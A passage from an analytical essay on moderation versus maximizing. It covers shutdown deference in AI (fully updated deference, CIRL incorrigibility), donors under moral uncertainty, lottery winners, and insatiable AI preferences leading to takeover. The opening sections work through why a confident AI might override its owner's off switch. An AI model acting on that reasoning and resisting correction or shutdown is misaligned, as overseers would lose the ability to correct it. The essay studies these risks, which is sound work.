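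A machine that values correction only as a source of information will also stop valuing it once it has learned all it can. Yudkowsky, on Arbital, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. If the machine can already predict that its owner will reach for the off switch, it learns nothing new when she does. It will then take whichever action it estimates is best, even if that means resisting her.

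The machine can expect to do better by acting at once even if it isn't certain that the action is good. Suppose that the owner makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. If the probability that the action is good is *p*, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 10*p* − 1 on average, and acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10. Acting at once is therefore better when *p* is above 90 percent. If the machine is 95 percent sure and the owner objects, its confidence should fall only to 68 percent, so by its own estimate it still does better to go ahead.

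One reply is that a good assistant should behave this way. A self-driving car that knows the road shouldn't stop on a motorway because a toddler pressed a button. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, shows that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers what they really want can do better for them than one that follows every order. If the machine has learned human preferences correctly, and those preferences include keeping control, it will have a reason to respect the switch even when it isn't uncertain about what people want.

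The outcome then depends on whether the machine has learned human preferences correctly. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), constructed cases in which an error in the machine's model of those preferences removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal version of Russell's proposal.) If every hypothesis the machine considers leaves out the same term, more evidence only makes it more confident in a wrong hypothesis. Milli and her colleagues also found that a mistaken model worsens performance, and suggested that robots should look for signs of such mistakes and lean toward obedience.

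Defenders can answer that the machine should start with a very wide range of hypotheses and rule nothing out. That helps with missing terms, but the machine still has to interpret what people do. A machine that watched the students in the snack experiments would see them order three different snacks and later ask for their favorite again. To learn what they want, it has to decide which of those choices was the mistake, and their behavior alone doesn't show which one it was.

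Another reply is that the learning will never end, since people are numerous and their preferences change. This is probably right, but it is a better reason to hedge than to defer. Waiting for a person's decision is useful only if the decision gives the machine information it lacks. If asking anyone would not help, as may be true of some moral uncertainty, the machine may still have reason to avoid staking everything on one answer, but it has no reason to leave the choice to its owner.

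A fully informed machine would not necessarily be immoderate either. Like the translator once she knows her own values, it could stop hedging and still balance the many things that people want. But if it had missed one of those things, it would be optimizing for an incomplete goal, as Dantzig's computer did, and unlike that computer, it would treat each objection as a probable human error.

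## Two donors under moral uncertainty

A donor choosing between helping sick children and helping caged hens may never find out which mattered more, whereas a student who orders snacks in advance will find out within weeks whether she still likes chocolate. On the value-uncertainty account, the donor's lasting doubt should keep her from giving all her money to one cause.

Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, produced two very large donors who handled moral uncertainty differently. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, directs the giving of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It deliberately divides their money among causes that depend on conflicting moral views. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, held one moral view with great confidence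 and defended gambling the whole world on it.

### Hens and children

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it for years, argues for dividing the money. He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors a certain kind of giving. People can doubt a worldview because they are unsure of the facts, of morality, or of how to reason under uncertainty.

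His clearest example compares malaria with egg farming. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25 percent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at a cent each. Anyone who values a hen's year as much as a person's should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Someone who values a person's year 100 times as much should still conclude that they do 100 times as much good. But if hens don't suffer in a way that matters morally, the campaigns do no good at all. The two causes are about equal only under a narrow range of views about how much hens matter.

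A gap this large is an argument against diversifying. Suppose a donor is 90 percent sure that hens count for nothing and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they count a tenth as much as people. On average, she still expects a dollar spent on hens to do 100 times as much good.

Karnofsky raises this objection to his own policy and accepts the attitude to risk behind it. An investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, but a foundation that accomplishes nothing faces no comparable penalty. Open Philanthropy therefore aimed to be risk neutral, that is, to care only about the average amount of good it could expect to do. So the two donors, at least officially, started from the same attitude to risk.

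### What it takes to split a budget

Suppose a donor has a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 60 percent in one moral view and 40 percent in another. Each view values only its own cause, and the stakes are equal. If every dollar does as much good as the one before, giving a share *s* of the budget to the first cause has an expected value of

0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) = 0.4 + 0.2*s*.

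The expected value rises until *s* reaches 1, so she should give everything to the first cause. That yields 0.6, whereas a 60/40 split yields 0.52. As with the snacks ordered in advance, uncertainty alone gives her no reason to split her donation, even if her credences are 51 and 49 percent.

Now let the returns to each cause diminish as a logarithm does, so that she maximizes

0.6 ln *s* + 0.4 ln(1 − *s*).

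The best split is the one where another dollar would add the same expected value to either cause, 0.6/*s* = 0.4/(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.6. Her budget shares match her credences. If she became 99 percent sure of the first view, she would divide the money 99 to 1, so she hedges less as she becomes more certain. This exact match is peculiar to logarithms. With square roots, credences of 60 and 40 percent give a split of about 69 to 31, and at 99 and 1 percent the second cause gets about a hundredth of a percent of the money.

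The assumption of equal stakes matters too. If the second cause does 10,000 times as much good per dollar according to the second view, a donor with only 1 percent credence in that view gives the cause 99 percent of the money, even with logarithmic returns. Diminishing returns keep a little money in every cause, but nearly all of it can still go to the cause favored by an improbable view, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

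Karnofsky also relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that a cause such as farm animal welfare could absorb tens of millions of dollars a year, and that ten times as much money would then accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose a donor is dividing a budget among ten worldviews, one of which looks five times as good as each of the others, and a tenth of the budget achieves 1 unit of good in any of the other nine. Giving everything to the favorite achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units, while an even split achieves 5 + 9 = 14. If the same rate of diminishing returns holds at every scale, the donor can do better still by giving the favorite about 53 percent and each of the others about 5 percent, which achieves about 15.7. Giving everything to the favorite would beat an even split only if the favorite looked more than nine times as good as each of the others.

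He also points out that these estimates could be badly wrong. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. An even division now achieves about 1,011 on average, while betting on the favorite achieves only 208. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify spreading the money here, because with constant returns the favorite would again come out ahead, by 1,040 to 1,011.

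These diminishing returns come mostly from the donor's circumstances. A funder runs short of good projects, capable charities and people to hire. If a field grows until it can use ten times as much money well, the case for spreading donations weakens, even if the donor has learned nothing new about morality. Karnofsky sees little sign of diminishing returns in cash transfers to the global poor. Some of what looks like hedging by a large foundation is therefore a response to a shortage of good things to fund, which fits the missing-options account.

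### Giving every view a share

The calculations so far add up value across moral views as if they used the same units. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this approach for views that can be compared. They call the strength of a view's support for an option its choiceworthiness, and they recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness,

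*EC*(*A*) = Σ *p*(*i*) × *CW*(*i*, *A*),

where *p*(*i*) is the credence in view *i* and *CW*(*i*, *A*) is how choiceworthy that view considers option *A*. The rule treats moral doubt like doubt about facts, and it makes sense of ordinary scruples. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that a lie would do a little good, worth 1, and 20 percent sure that it would be a serious wrong, worth −10. The average is −1.2, so she shouldn't lie, although she thinks the lie is probably fine.

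A view about rights and a view about happiness are hard to compare because they have no common units. For views that measure strength of support but share no units, the three philosophers propose rescaling each one so that its scores have the same variance across the options. For views that only rank options, they propose a voting rule. Rescaling limits the influence of views that assign enormous stakes, but it doesn't produce hedging. With constant returns and credences of 60 and 40 percent, the whole budget still goes to the option the first view favors.

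Ord has also worked on a rival approach. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Toby Newberry and Ord imagine that each moral view sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to the donor's credence in it, and that the delegates bargain and vote. Under simple majority rule, 60 delegates for the children would always outvote 40 for the hens. Newberry and Ord therefore discuss a rule under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives a minority something to bargain with.

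The 40 delegates for the hens then start with a 40 percent chance of controlling the whole budget. If returns diminish, both sides prefer a guaranteed split. If returns are constant, risk-neutral delegates value 40 percent of the money for certain as much as a 40 percent chance of all of it, so they have no reason to compromise. They can still trade across decisions. For example, a party that cares mainly about honesty could give up its claim on the budget in return for a ban on deceiving donors.

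A formal bargaining rule can guarantee each moral view a share of the budget even with constant returns. One version, adapted from a solution by the mathematician John Nash, maximizes *s*^0.6 × (1 − *s*)^0.4 and splits the budget 60/40. Its logarithm is the same formula as before, so the rule builds in diminishing returns. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt found bargaining between moral views somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but tentatively preferred the latter overall.

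Karnofsky offers a bargain of his own, in which ten people with irreconcilable values must agree on how to use money before they know which of them will be rich. If the rich one funds only her own cause, each person has a one-in-ten chance of seeing 2 units of good by her own standards, or 0.2 on average. If they agree that whoever is rich will fund all ten causes equally, everyone gets 1. The rich person then achieves half as much by her own standards as she could have, but everyone would sign the agreement beforehand. This too depends on diminishing returns. If returns were constant, giving one cause all the money would produce 10 units, so the average would be 1 either way and risk-neutral people would have no reason to make the agreement.

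### How the division has changed

Just over a year later, Karnofsky's *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018) described a more explicit procedure. The foundation would divide its capital among "buckets", each representing a worldview about which beings matter morally, how much animals matter, and how to weigh future people against present ones. The size of a bucket would depend on the credence in its worldview, the total value at stake if that worldview is right, and fairness agreements between worldviews. The first two resemble expected choiceworthiness and the third resembles a parliament, so the foundation was mixing two theories that philosophers usually treat as rivals. Karnofsky expected the buckets focused on the long-term future to receive at least half the capital in total.

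By the time it changed its name, the organization had directed more than $4 billion to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Over the previous two years, other donors had also given more than $300 million on its advice, mostly to global health. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes the organization as a funder and adviser that works with many donors. Its spending therefore reflects its moral doubts less closely, because outside donors bring their own worldviews and the overall mix of spending depends partly on who asks for advice.

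New estimates have changed the amounts too. The foundation committed $300 million to GiveWell for 2023 to 2025, and GiveWell did not expect the support to continue after that. Coefficient Giving renewed it, partly because it had re-estimated how cost-effective GiveWell's recommendations have to be.

The foundation's division of money is only moderate evidence for the value-uncertainty account, since Karnofsky also gave practical reasons for working on many causes: staff in one field learn from those in another, a foundation that covers several worldviews is useful to donors who hold any of them, and having staff in place lets the foundation expand quickly if it changes its mind. But keeping options open can delay action. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that the foundation had identified lead poisoning as a possible cause in 2019 but acted slowly, partly because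 it was waiting for more data, while lead continued to do irreversible harm to children.

### Double or nothing

By 2022 Bankman-Fried had become the largest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, as Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours said when introducing him on a podcast. In another interview that year, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Cowen (2022) asked whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism should be risk neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried replied, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about."

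Cowen, an economist, then described a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first wanted to be sure that the two Earths couldn't interact, since people might have colonized the second one anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know that the offer was genuine, then agreed to "take the pure hypothetical". When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." (The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a gamble with infinite expected winnings that hardly anyone would pay much to play.) He never plainly said yes, but he defended playing and named no point at which he would stop.

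The gamble is attractive because each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, a gain of 2 percent. After 20 rounds, expected value has grown by almost half. But all of that value comes from the case where something survives, which leaves more than a million Earths and has a probability of 0.51^20, or about 1.4 in a million.

The game also causes trouble for a committed risk-neutral player. A plan to stop after 21 rounds looks better than a plan to stop after 20, and 22 better still, so no stopping point is best. Yet never stopping leads to destruction with probability 1.

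Diminishing returns would change the answer. Suppose a gambler whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth can stake any fraction *f* of it at the same odds. She maximizes

0.51 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.49 ln(1 − *f*),

and the best stake is *f* = 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, or 2 percent of what she has. She never goes broke. Cowen's game allows no partial stakes, so she would refuse it, and she would also refuse if the chance of losing everything were one in a billion, because the logarithm of nothing is minus infinity. That seems too cautious, which suggests that a logarithm isn't quite right for the value of the world either.

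In a Twitter thread in December 2020, Bankman-Fried considered a bet with a 10 percent chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Under logarithmic utility, someone with $100,000 should risk about $10,000. He said he would risk more like $50,000, because his utility was closer to linear. That is still less than the full $100,000 he should have risked if his utility were strictly linear.

In the interview, he agreed when Cowen called him a fairly pure Benthamite, so he had little moral doubt to hedge, and his answer isn't an example of hedging badly. A small doubt might have been enough for him to turn down the game. If he had given 10 percent credence to a view on which a second Earth has no value but the loss of this one counts in full, the expected choiceworthiness of a round would have been 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.49, or about −0.03, taking the world's present value as 1. Moral uncertainty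 produces restraint here without diminishing returns or bargaining, because refusing is safe and loses little on either view, whereas no way of splitting a budget satisfies both.

He was less ambitious in choosing what to eat. He told Cowen that he had no objection in principle to eating animals that had lived happy lives, but that he avoided all meat because judging each meal took too much thought. He had tried deciding case by case for six months and had kept ordering steak and cheese sandwiches.

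### The fraud

FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy the following year, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. The appeals court upheld his conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon. In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review the case. The government's response was due on November 16, according to *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (EconoTimes, 2026). The petition appears to be still pending.

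At the sentencing, Judge Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen 2024) quotes this remark alongside the passage from the interview. Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had testified that he talked about accepting such a coin toss if winning it would make the world more than twice as good.

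It is uncertain whether the fraud was the same gamble made with other people's money. The appeals court found that he had reassured customers while spending their deposits on real estate, political contributions and investments. Many people commit fraud without holding any theory of social welfare, and someone who cared only about total welfare would be unlikely to buy beachfront property. A competent risk-neutral utilitarian might also have condemned the scheme because it harmed customers and the causes he supported. He also had access to billions of dollars belonging to strangers, which few donors ever have.

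The contrast with Open Philanthropy is therefore suggestive at best. It involves only two cases, both famous because of how they turned out, and compares an organization with a staff and published reasons to one man who lied about his business. It can illustrate how assumptions about returns and moral confidence lead to moderate or extreme conclusions, but we can't infer from it how often donors with those assumptions act on them.

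### A warning from inside the movement

Two months before FTX collapsed, Karnofsky published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* ("EA" is effective altruism). His central claim was that "maximization is perilous unless you're sure you have the right maximand", meaning the thing to be maximized. He argued that effective altruists try to maximize something they can neither define nor measure.

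This worry is the problem of the omitted term again. A donor can have it while feeling sure of her values, so it differs from having to choose between two well-defined views. Karnofsky thought effective altruists mostly avoided the dangers, but he credited their good judgment and dislike of radicalism rather than the movement's core ideas. He therefore wanted members to keep bringing in pluralism and moderation from outside those ideas. Their common sense made up for what the core ideas left out, as an ordinary eater's makes up for the salt limit missing from Dantzig's diet. After the collapse, he wrote that he would keep most of the essay but be less reassuring about how well people were avoiding the pitfalls.

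A maximizer can reply that this is just advice about how to maximize. If pushing a rough measure of the good too far does harm, someone who wants the most good will stop earlier. That is correct, but to follow the advice she needs some idea of how wrong her measure is, and she may be most confident in it when it leaves out something important.

### Whether a better reasoner could settle it

The value-uncertainty account predicts that hedging will disappear as an agent learns its values, so what it predicts for more capable agents depends on whether learning removes moral uncertainty. It surely removes some, because how much hens suffer in cages and how many companies keep their promises are questions of fact, which a more capable researcher should answer better.

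The moral part is harder. If reasoning can discover moral truths, a better reasoner should get closer to them. The donor with logarithmic returns would then move from 60/40 toward 99/1. She would still end up moderate if the truth involved many values with diminishing returns, but extreme if classical utilitarianism were true and the best use of money had no ceiling.

If there are no such truths, moral uncertainty may be doubt about what one would endorse after thinking for long enough. Different starting points, or the same arguments in a different order, could then lead to different conclusions. Even an ideal reasoner who saw all of these conclusions might have no grounds for choosing among them. Karnofsky thought that more intelligent reflection might reveal one worldview to be best, but also that some people might still differ over animals however much they learned.

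Professional philosophers divided fairly evenly between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. This disagreement suggests that human-level intelligence isn't enough to settle the question, but it is weak evidence that nobody could, since human philosophers have limited time and inherit many of their intuitions.

Greater ability could also make an agent more extreme while leaving it just as uncertain. A better reasoner will think of more moral views, including strange ones with enormous stakes. If it maximizes expected choiceworthiness and has one-in-a-million credence in a view whose stakes are ten billion times larger than any other view's, that view will dominate its decisions. In a parliament, the same view would hold only one seat in a million.

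An agent's caution also depends on what it expects to learn. If it expects an answer to the moral question, it has good reason to avoid irreversible steps, such as playing Cowen's game, until the answer arrives. If it decides that no answer will come, it loses that reason to wait. Whether it still divides its resources then depends on its returns and on whether it lets the losing views bargain.

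## Lottery winners and the very rich

Winning the lottery gives people money without making them quicker, wiser or more certain of what they want, so it is a good test of the missing-options account. If people are moderate because they lack money, winners should start pursuing some goal as far as they can. Under the other three accounts, winners could behave much as they did before.

### What winners do with the money

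In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) followed 200,937 working-age Swedes who had played three lotteries. People who buy more tickets win more and may differ in other ways, so the researchers compared players only within groups where chance determined the size of the prize. One group was the 1,509 people who each won exactly one fixed prize in the December 1990 draw for a savings account that paid prizes instead of interest. Most prizes in the full sample were tiny, but almost 1,500 were worth more than a million kronor (about $140,000), or roughly six years of a typical Swede's disposable income.

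Winning a million kronor lowered a person's yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 percent of the average, for more than ten years. Most of the drop came from shorter hours. Winners worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week for each million won, or 4 percent of an average week, and the share who worked at all fell by two percentage points. Cesarini and colleagues found no sign that winners changed employer, occupation or industry. Winners' income from self-employment fell, so few seem to have used the money to start ambitious ventures.

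Americans reacted more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to compare 90,731 people of working age who had won at least $30,000 with people who won later. The median prize was about $44,000 per adult after tax. The records show earnings but not hours worked. For every extra dollar a year from the prize, winners earned 52 cents less and spent an estimated 58 cents more. (The two add up to more than a dollar because winners also paid 11 cents less tax on their earnings.) They saved most of the money, much as if they had planned to spread it evenly over the rest of their lives.

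About half of the fall in winners' wages came from people who stopped working altogether. This is a corner solution of a sort, since their paid work drops to zero, but they can still divide their time among many other activities.

These results count against the missing-options account, at least for the options that a prize of this size opens up. But a prize of $44,000 comes to about $1,900 a year when spread over a lifetime, and few people would expect that to turn anyone into a fanatic. Only a tenth of the American winners gained more than $200,000.

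Americans who won less than $300,000 in the lottery cut their household's yearly earnings by more than $5.50 for every $100 they won, but those who won more than $1 million cut them by less than $1 per $100. Golosov and colleagues point out that earnings can't fall below zero. Once a winner has quit her job, more money can't buy her more time away from it, so the rest has to go to something else.

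### How a balance changes as the budget grows

To extend their results over a whole lifetime, Cesarini and colleagues used a model in which people value two things, consumption (above a bare minimum) and free time, each with logarithmic returns. The weights that fitted best were about 0.87 for consumption and 0.13 for free time. An agent with two logarithmic terms divides each extra krona in the same proportions however many it has. In the simplest case the weights are equal, both goods cost the same, and the agent maximizes

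ln *x* + ln *y*.

It spends half its budget on each, whether the budget is ten or ten million.

In the Swedish model, the worker uses some of any extra money to work less, until she stops working entirely. If we ignore the bare minimum and look at a single year, she reaches that point when her income from other sources is about six and a half times a full-time salary. After that, she no longer balances free time against consumption, and all extra money goes to consumption.

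A balance can also disappear without any limit of this kind. Suppose the agent maximizes

ln *x* + 0.001*y*,

again at equal prices. One more unit of *x* adds about 1/*x*, and one more unit of *y* always adds 0.001. While *x* is below 1,000 it is the better buy, so the agent spends everything on it. Above 1,000 it is the worse buy, and everything further goes to *y*. With a budget of 10,000, *y* takes 90 percent. With a million it takes 99.9 percent.

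This agent was unbalanced even when it was poor. But if *x* is five separate goods, each with its own logarithmic term, the agent divides a small budget evenly among them and looks moderate until it has 1,000 of each.

| Budget | Share spent on *y*: ln *x* + ln *y* | Share spent on *y*: ln *x* + 0.001*y* | Share spent on *y*: five logarithmic goods and 0.001*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
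| 10,000 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

An agent that is balanced at a small scale therefore won't necessarily be balanced at a large one. As the budget grows, the term that saturates most slowly comes to get most of it. Someone who watched the third agent only with budgets below 5,000 wouldn't learn that it cared about *y*, and the agent might not know either unless it could work out its best choice with a budget of a million.

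This means the complete-objective account requires the returns on every term to diminish at about the same rate, not just to diminish. The freelance translator kept her balance when she gained 50 hours because both of her terms were square roots.

In one respect, the takeover is less drastic than the percentages make it seem. The agent with a million has stopped adding units of *x*, but it still has the same 1,000 it had with 10,000.

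### Why the very rich keep saving

If people have a slow term of this kind, it should be easiest to see in the people with the most money. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argued that some of the very rich have one, namely wealth itself.

In the standard theory, people save in order to spend later, so they should run down their wealth before they die. But in the surveys Carroll used, the wealth of the richest 1 percent of American households stopped growing at around 65 and didn't noticeably fall afterwards. These households also own far more than the theory can explain. Even simulated savers who care about next year exactly as much as this one accumulate much less.

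Carroll found little evidence that the rich save mainly for their children. Only 4 percent of the richest households in a 1992 survey named an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving. Among the wealthy elderly, 23 percent of those with children said they had spent more than their income that year, compared with essentially none of those without children. In a study of Americans who died in 1982 and owed estate tax, people without children left about as much as parents did. The samples of childless rich people are small, but if children were the main motive, parents should spend less and leave more than people without children.

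Carroll concluded that the simplest explanation is a second term in the objective. Some people want to have wealth, or want the power and status that come with having it. In his model a person divides her lifetime resources between consumption, *c*, and wealth she never spends, *w*. With one convenient choice of numbers, she maximizes

−1/*c* + ln(*w* + 100).

Her best choice satisfies *c*² = *w* + 100. If she has 10 units, she consumes them all. If she has 110, she consumes 14 and keeps 96, and if she has 10,000, she consumes 100 and keeps 9,900. Consumption and kept wealth both have diminishing returns here, but the returns to consumption diminish faster, so as she gets richer she consumes more units but a smaller share of what she has, from all of it down to 1 percent. Francis (2008) found that adding this kind of preference to a standard model reproduces much of the concentration of wealth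 in the United States, as well as how people keep accumulating wealth after they retire.

Evidence from Norway suggests a more ordinary explanation: rich households held on to houses and shares that rose in value, but did not set aside a larger share of their income. Norway taxes wealth as well as income, so its records cover every household's assets. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2019) uses these records to calculate saving rates from 2005 to 2015. Leaving out gains in asset prices, the paper finds that households with positive wealth saved about 7 percent of their income, almost regardless of how rich they were. With those gains included, the rate rose from around zero for households with no wealth to 35 percent for the top 1 percent.

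An owner who keeps her shares while they double in value may love wealth, or she may never have got round to selling. Fagereng and colleagues suggest that selling can be costly, or that the whole population's demand for assets may have shifted. They also mention that people may misjudge how prices will move. If she keeps her shares because selling is costly, her case is closer to that of the house seller who stops searching than to Carroll's second term. If selling and finding good uses for the money took no effort, an owner who had merely neglected her shares would start to spend, but one who valued the wealth would not.

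American data are more consistent with Carroll's explanation. *Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025) compares households' wealth with their lifetime earnings and finds the ratio clearly higher only in the top one or two tenths of earners. The gap shrinks when unrealized gains are left out, but the ratio is still higher for the top tenth than for the rest. However, *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States* (Van Langenhove, 2026) attributes more than 80 percent of the saving of the wealthiest tenth to rising asset prices. So probably most saving by the rich comes from holding on to assets as they rise in price, and some is deliberate.

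None of this shows how wealth changes people, because people do not become rich at random. Someone who wants wealth for its own sake is more likely to end up with a lot of it. Suppose one person in a hundred wants wealth for its own sake and has a 1 percent chance of becoming very rich, against 0.01 percent for everyone else. About half of the very rich will then value wealth for itself, even though getting rich changed nobody's behavior and the other 99 percent of the population would have used the money differently. Fagereng and colleagues found that the Norwegian pattern hardly changed when they compared households of similar age, income and past saving, which reduces this concern, but they call their results descriptive and claim no causal effect of wealth.

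Selection also hides generosity, because a rich person who gives enough away stops being one of the very rich. Andrew Carnegie gave away more than 90 percent of his fortune before he died, so a survey of the wealthy at the end of his life would have missed much of what he did with it. There is little other evidence on giving. In the 1982 estates, people with children had given slightly more to charity during their lives than people without, which is odd if children and charities compete for the same money. Still, Carnegie's example shows that the term that dominates a large budget can be something other than consumption or accumulated wealth.

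### Satiable and insatiable preferences

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the slow-term argument to AI in *Can the AI be satisfied*, another If Anyone Builds It supplement. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't stockpile it. Most people would, however, keep improving the world for as long as they saw easy ways to do so. Someone with both preferences is insatiable overall. Likewise, an AI with 999 easily satisfied preferences and one open-ended preference would still have a use for all the resources it could get.

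They add that complicated goals make this more likely. If each preference has an independent 5 percent chance of being insatiable, an agent with 20 preferences has a 64 percent chance of having at least one insatiable preference, and an agent with 100 is almost certain to have one. This is a problem for anyone reassured by the complete-objective account, because the many terms that make people look balanced at their present scale also make a runaway term likely at a larger one.

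The arithmetic is right, but the argument requires a term that doesn't saturate, or that saturates more slowly than the rest. A list of only logarithmic terms never produces a takeover, however long it is. The argument also assumes that the terms are just added together. Slote's moderate person counts "far more than I need" as a reason to refuse, and this preference works against the others as they favor taking more.

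We also can't infer from the takeover what the winning term is like. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an insatiable preference is the wish to make the world better, and most people would be glad if their neighbors had it. The term can also have many parts. Suppose we replace 0.001*y* with 0.002√(*ab*), where *a* and *b* are two different goods at the same price. Doubling the spending on both goods doubles the value, so this term never saturates, and it takes 90 percent of a budget of 10,000, just as *y* did. But the best way to spend those 9,000 units is 4,500 on each good, and the split stays even at every larger budget, so an insatiable agent can still balance its spending between goods.

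What does seem dangerous is an insatiable term that leaves other people out, even if there is no malice in it. Yudkowsky and Soares point to chimpanzees. Hardly anyone wants them gone, and some people work hard to protect them, but people also want land and timber, and chimpanzees live where the land and timber are. (The damage here comes from omitted terms, as it did with Dantzig's diet.)

Yudkowsky and Soares have a second argument for the same conclusion, which doesn't need an insatiable preference. An AI that only wanted one car to be red could always use another sensor or another wall to be slightly surer that it was. This argument is weaker. Suppose the chance of failure is already down to one in a thousand and each further unit of resources halves it. The tenth unit then adds less than a millionth of the value of the goal. An agent that cared about leaving that unit with its present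 owner even a millionth as much as it cared about the car would stop at nine. So the pursuit of certainty can lead an agent to take everything only if it has no other preference, however weak, that favors leaving resources alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI may well lack even that weak preference, but then the disagreement is about which preferences the AI has and no longer about whether they can be satiated.

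### Which values keep asking for more

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines the related question of how, under different moral views, the most value a civilization could achieve grows with the resources it controls. Moorhouse and MacAskill score human extinction as 0 and the best future we could realistically reach as 1, and they call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5.

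On a linear view, twice the resources allow twice the value. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, is roughly linear. Such a view is extremely demanding. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only our own would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. The resources must also go to the best uses, which are probably far better than ordinary ones.

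A view with a ceiling on value is usually no easier to satisfy than one without, and in practice it also favors getting as much as possible. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and the universe already contains a vast amount of good and bad elsewhere, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, any smooth curve is close to a straight line. A millionaire with logarithmic returns to money, for example, gains almost exactly as much from her second extra hundred dollars as from her first.

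A modest share of the resources is enough only if the ceiling is low and applies to the difference that humanity makes. Even then, much depends on how the view counts bad things. If it scores goods and bads separately, each with its own ceiling, the goods reach their ceiling early and nearly all the remaining concern is with the bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that in a civilization spread over 10²² stars, one star system's worth of suffering could be enough to keep the future from being mostly great. An agent with these values would have all the goods it wanted and would spend the rest of its resources guarding against bad things.

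A view that subtracts bads from goods first, and applies the ceiling afterwards, really is relaxed. But it oddly implies that a million galaxies of misery, with just enough happy galaxies to cancel them, would be worth no more than extinction, and that adding one pleasant solar system would make the whole future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most plausible moral views are demanding in one way or another.

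Their essay is about which futures would be best, not what an agent will do. They say that a person can think a gamble has the better expected outcome and still think it wrong to take. Most of what people want for themselves would also take far less than one galaxy's resources to satisfy. The result matters mainly for agents that act on an impartial view of the good and put few limits on how they pursue it. Bankman-Fried defended this attitude when Cowen described the double-or-nothing game.

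Even those agents, with their limitless appetite, could build very different things. On a linear view, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best plan is to repeat it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it might be a whole planet that lasts for ages, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The planet could hold a mix of friendships, arguments and gardens, like the even split between *a* and *b* at every scale, while repeating the sugar cube would resemble making paperclips, except that the copies would have good experiences.

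We can't use lottery prizes to estimate how many people have a slow term of the worrying sort. Someone who wins millions can buy what others are willing to sell, but she can't make anyone obey her. Even if she wanted unlimited power over other people, she could cut her working hours after the win and look as moderate as the other winners.

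## Leopold II in Belgium and in the Congo

Evidence of what people do with unlimited power over others has to come from history. Comparing rulers is difficult because one king may be milder than another because of his character rather than the limits on his power. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, Bueno de Mesquita (2007) avoids this problem by studying one man who ruled both Belgium and the Congo at the same time.

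Leopold II was king of the Belgians from 1865 until his death in 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State, a territory more than 75 times the size of Belgium, as his personal property. In Belgium he had to work with a constitution he openly regretted and with cabinets that needed the support of an elected parliament, though early in his reign only 137,000 of nearly six million people could vote. He still had a good deal of influence and twice got rid of cabinets whose policies he disliked.

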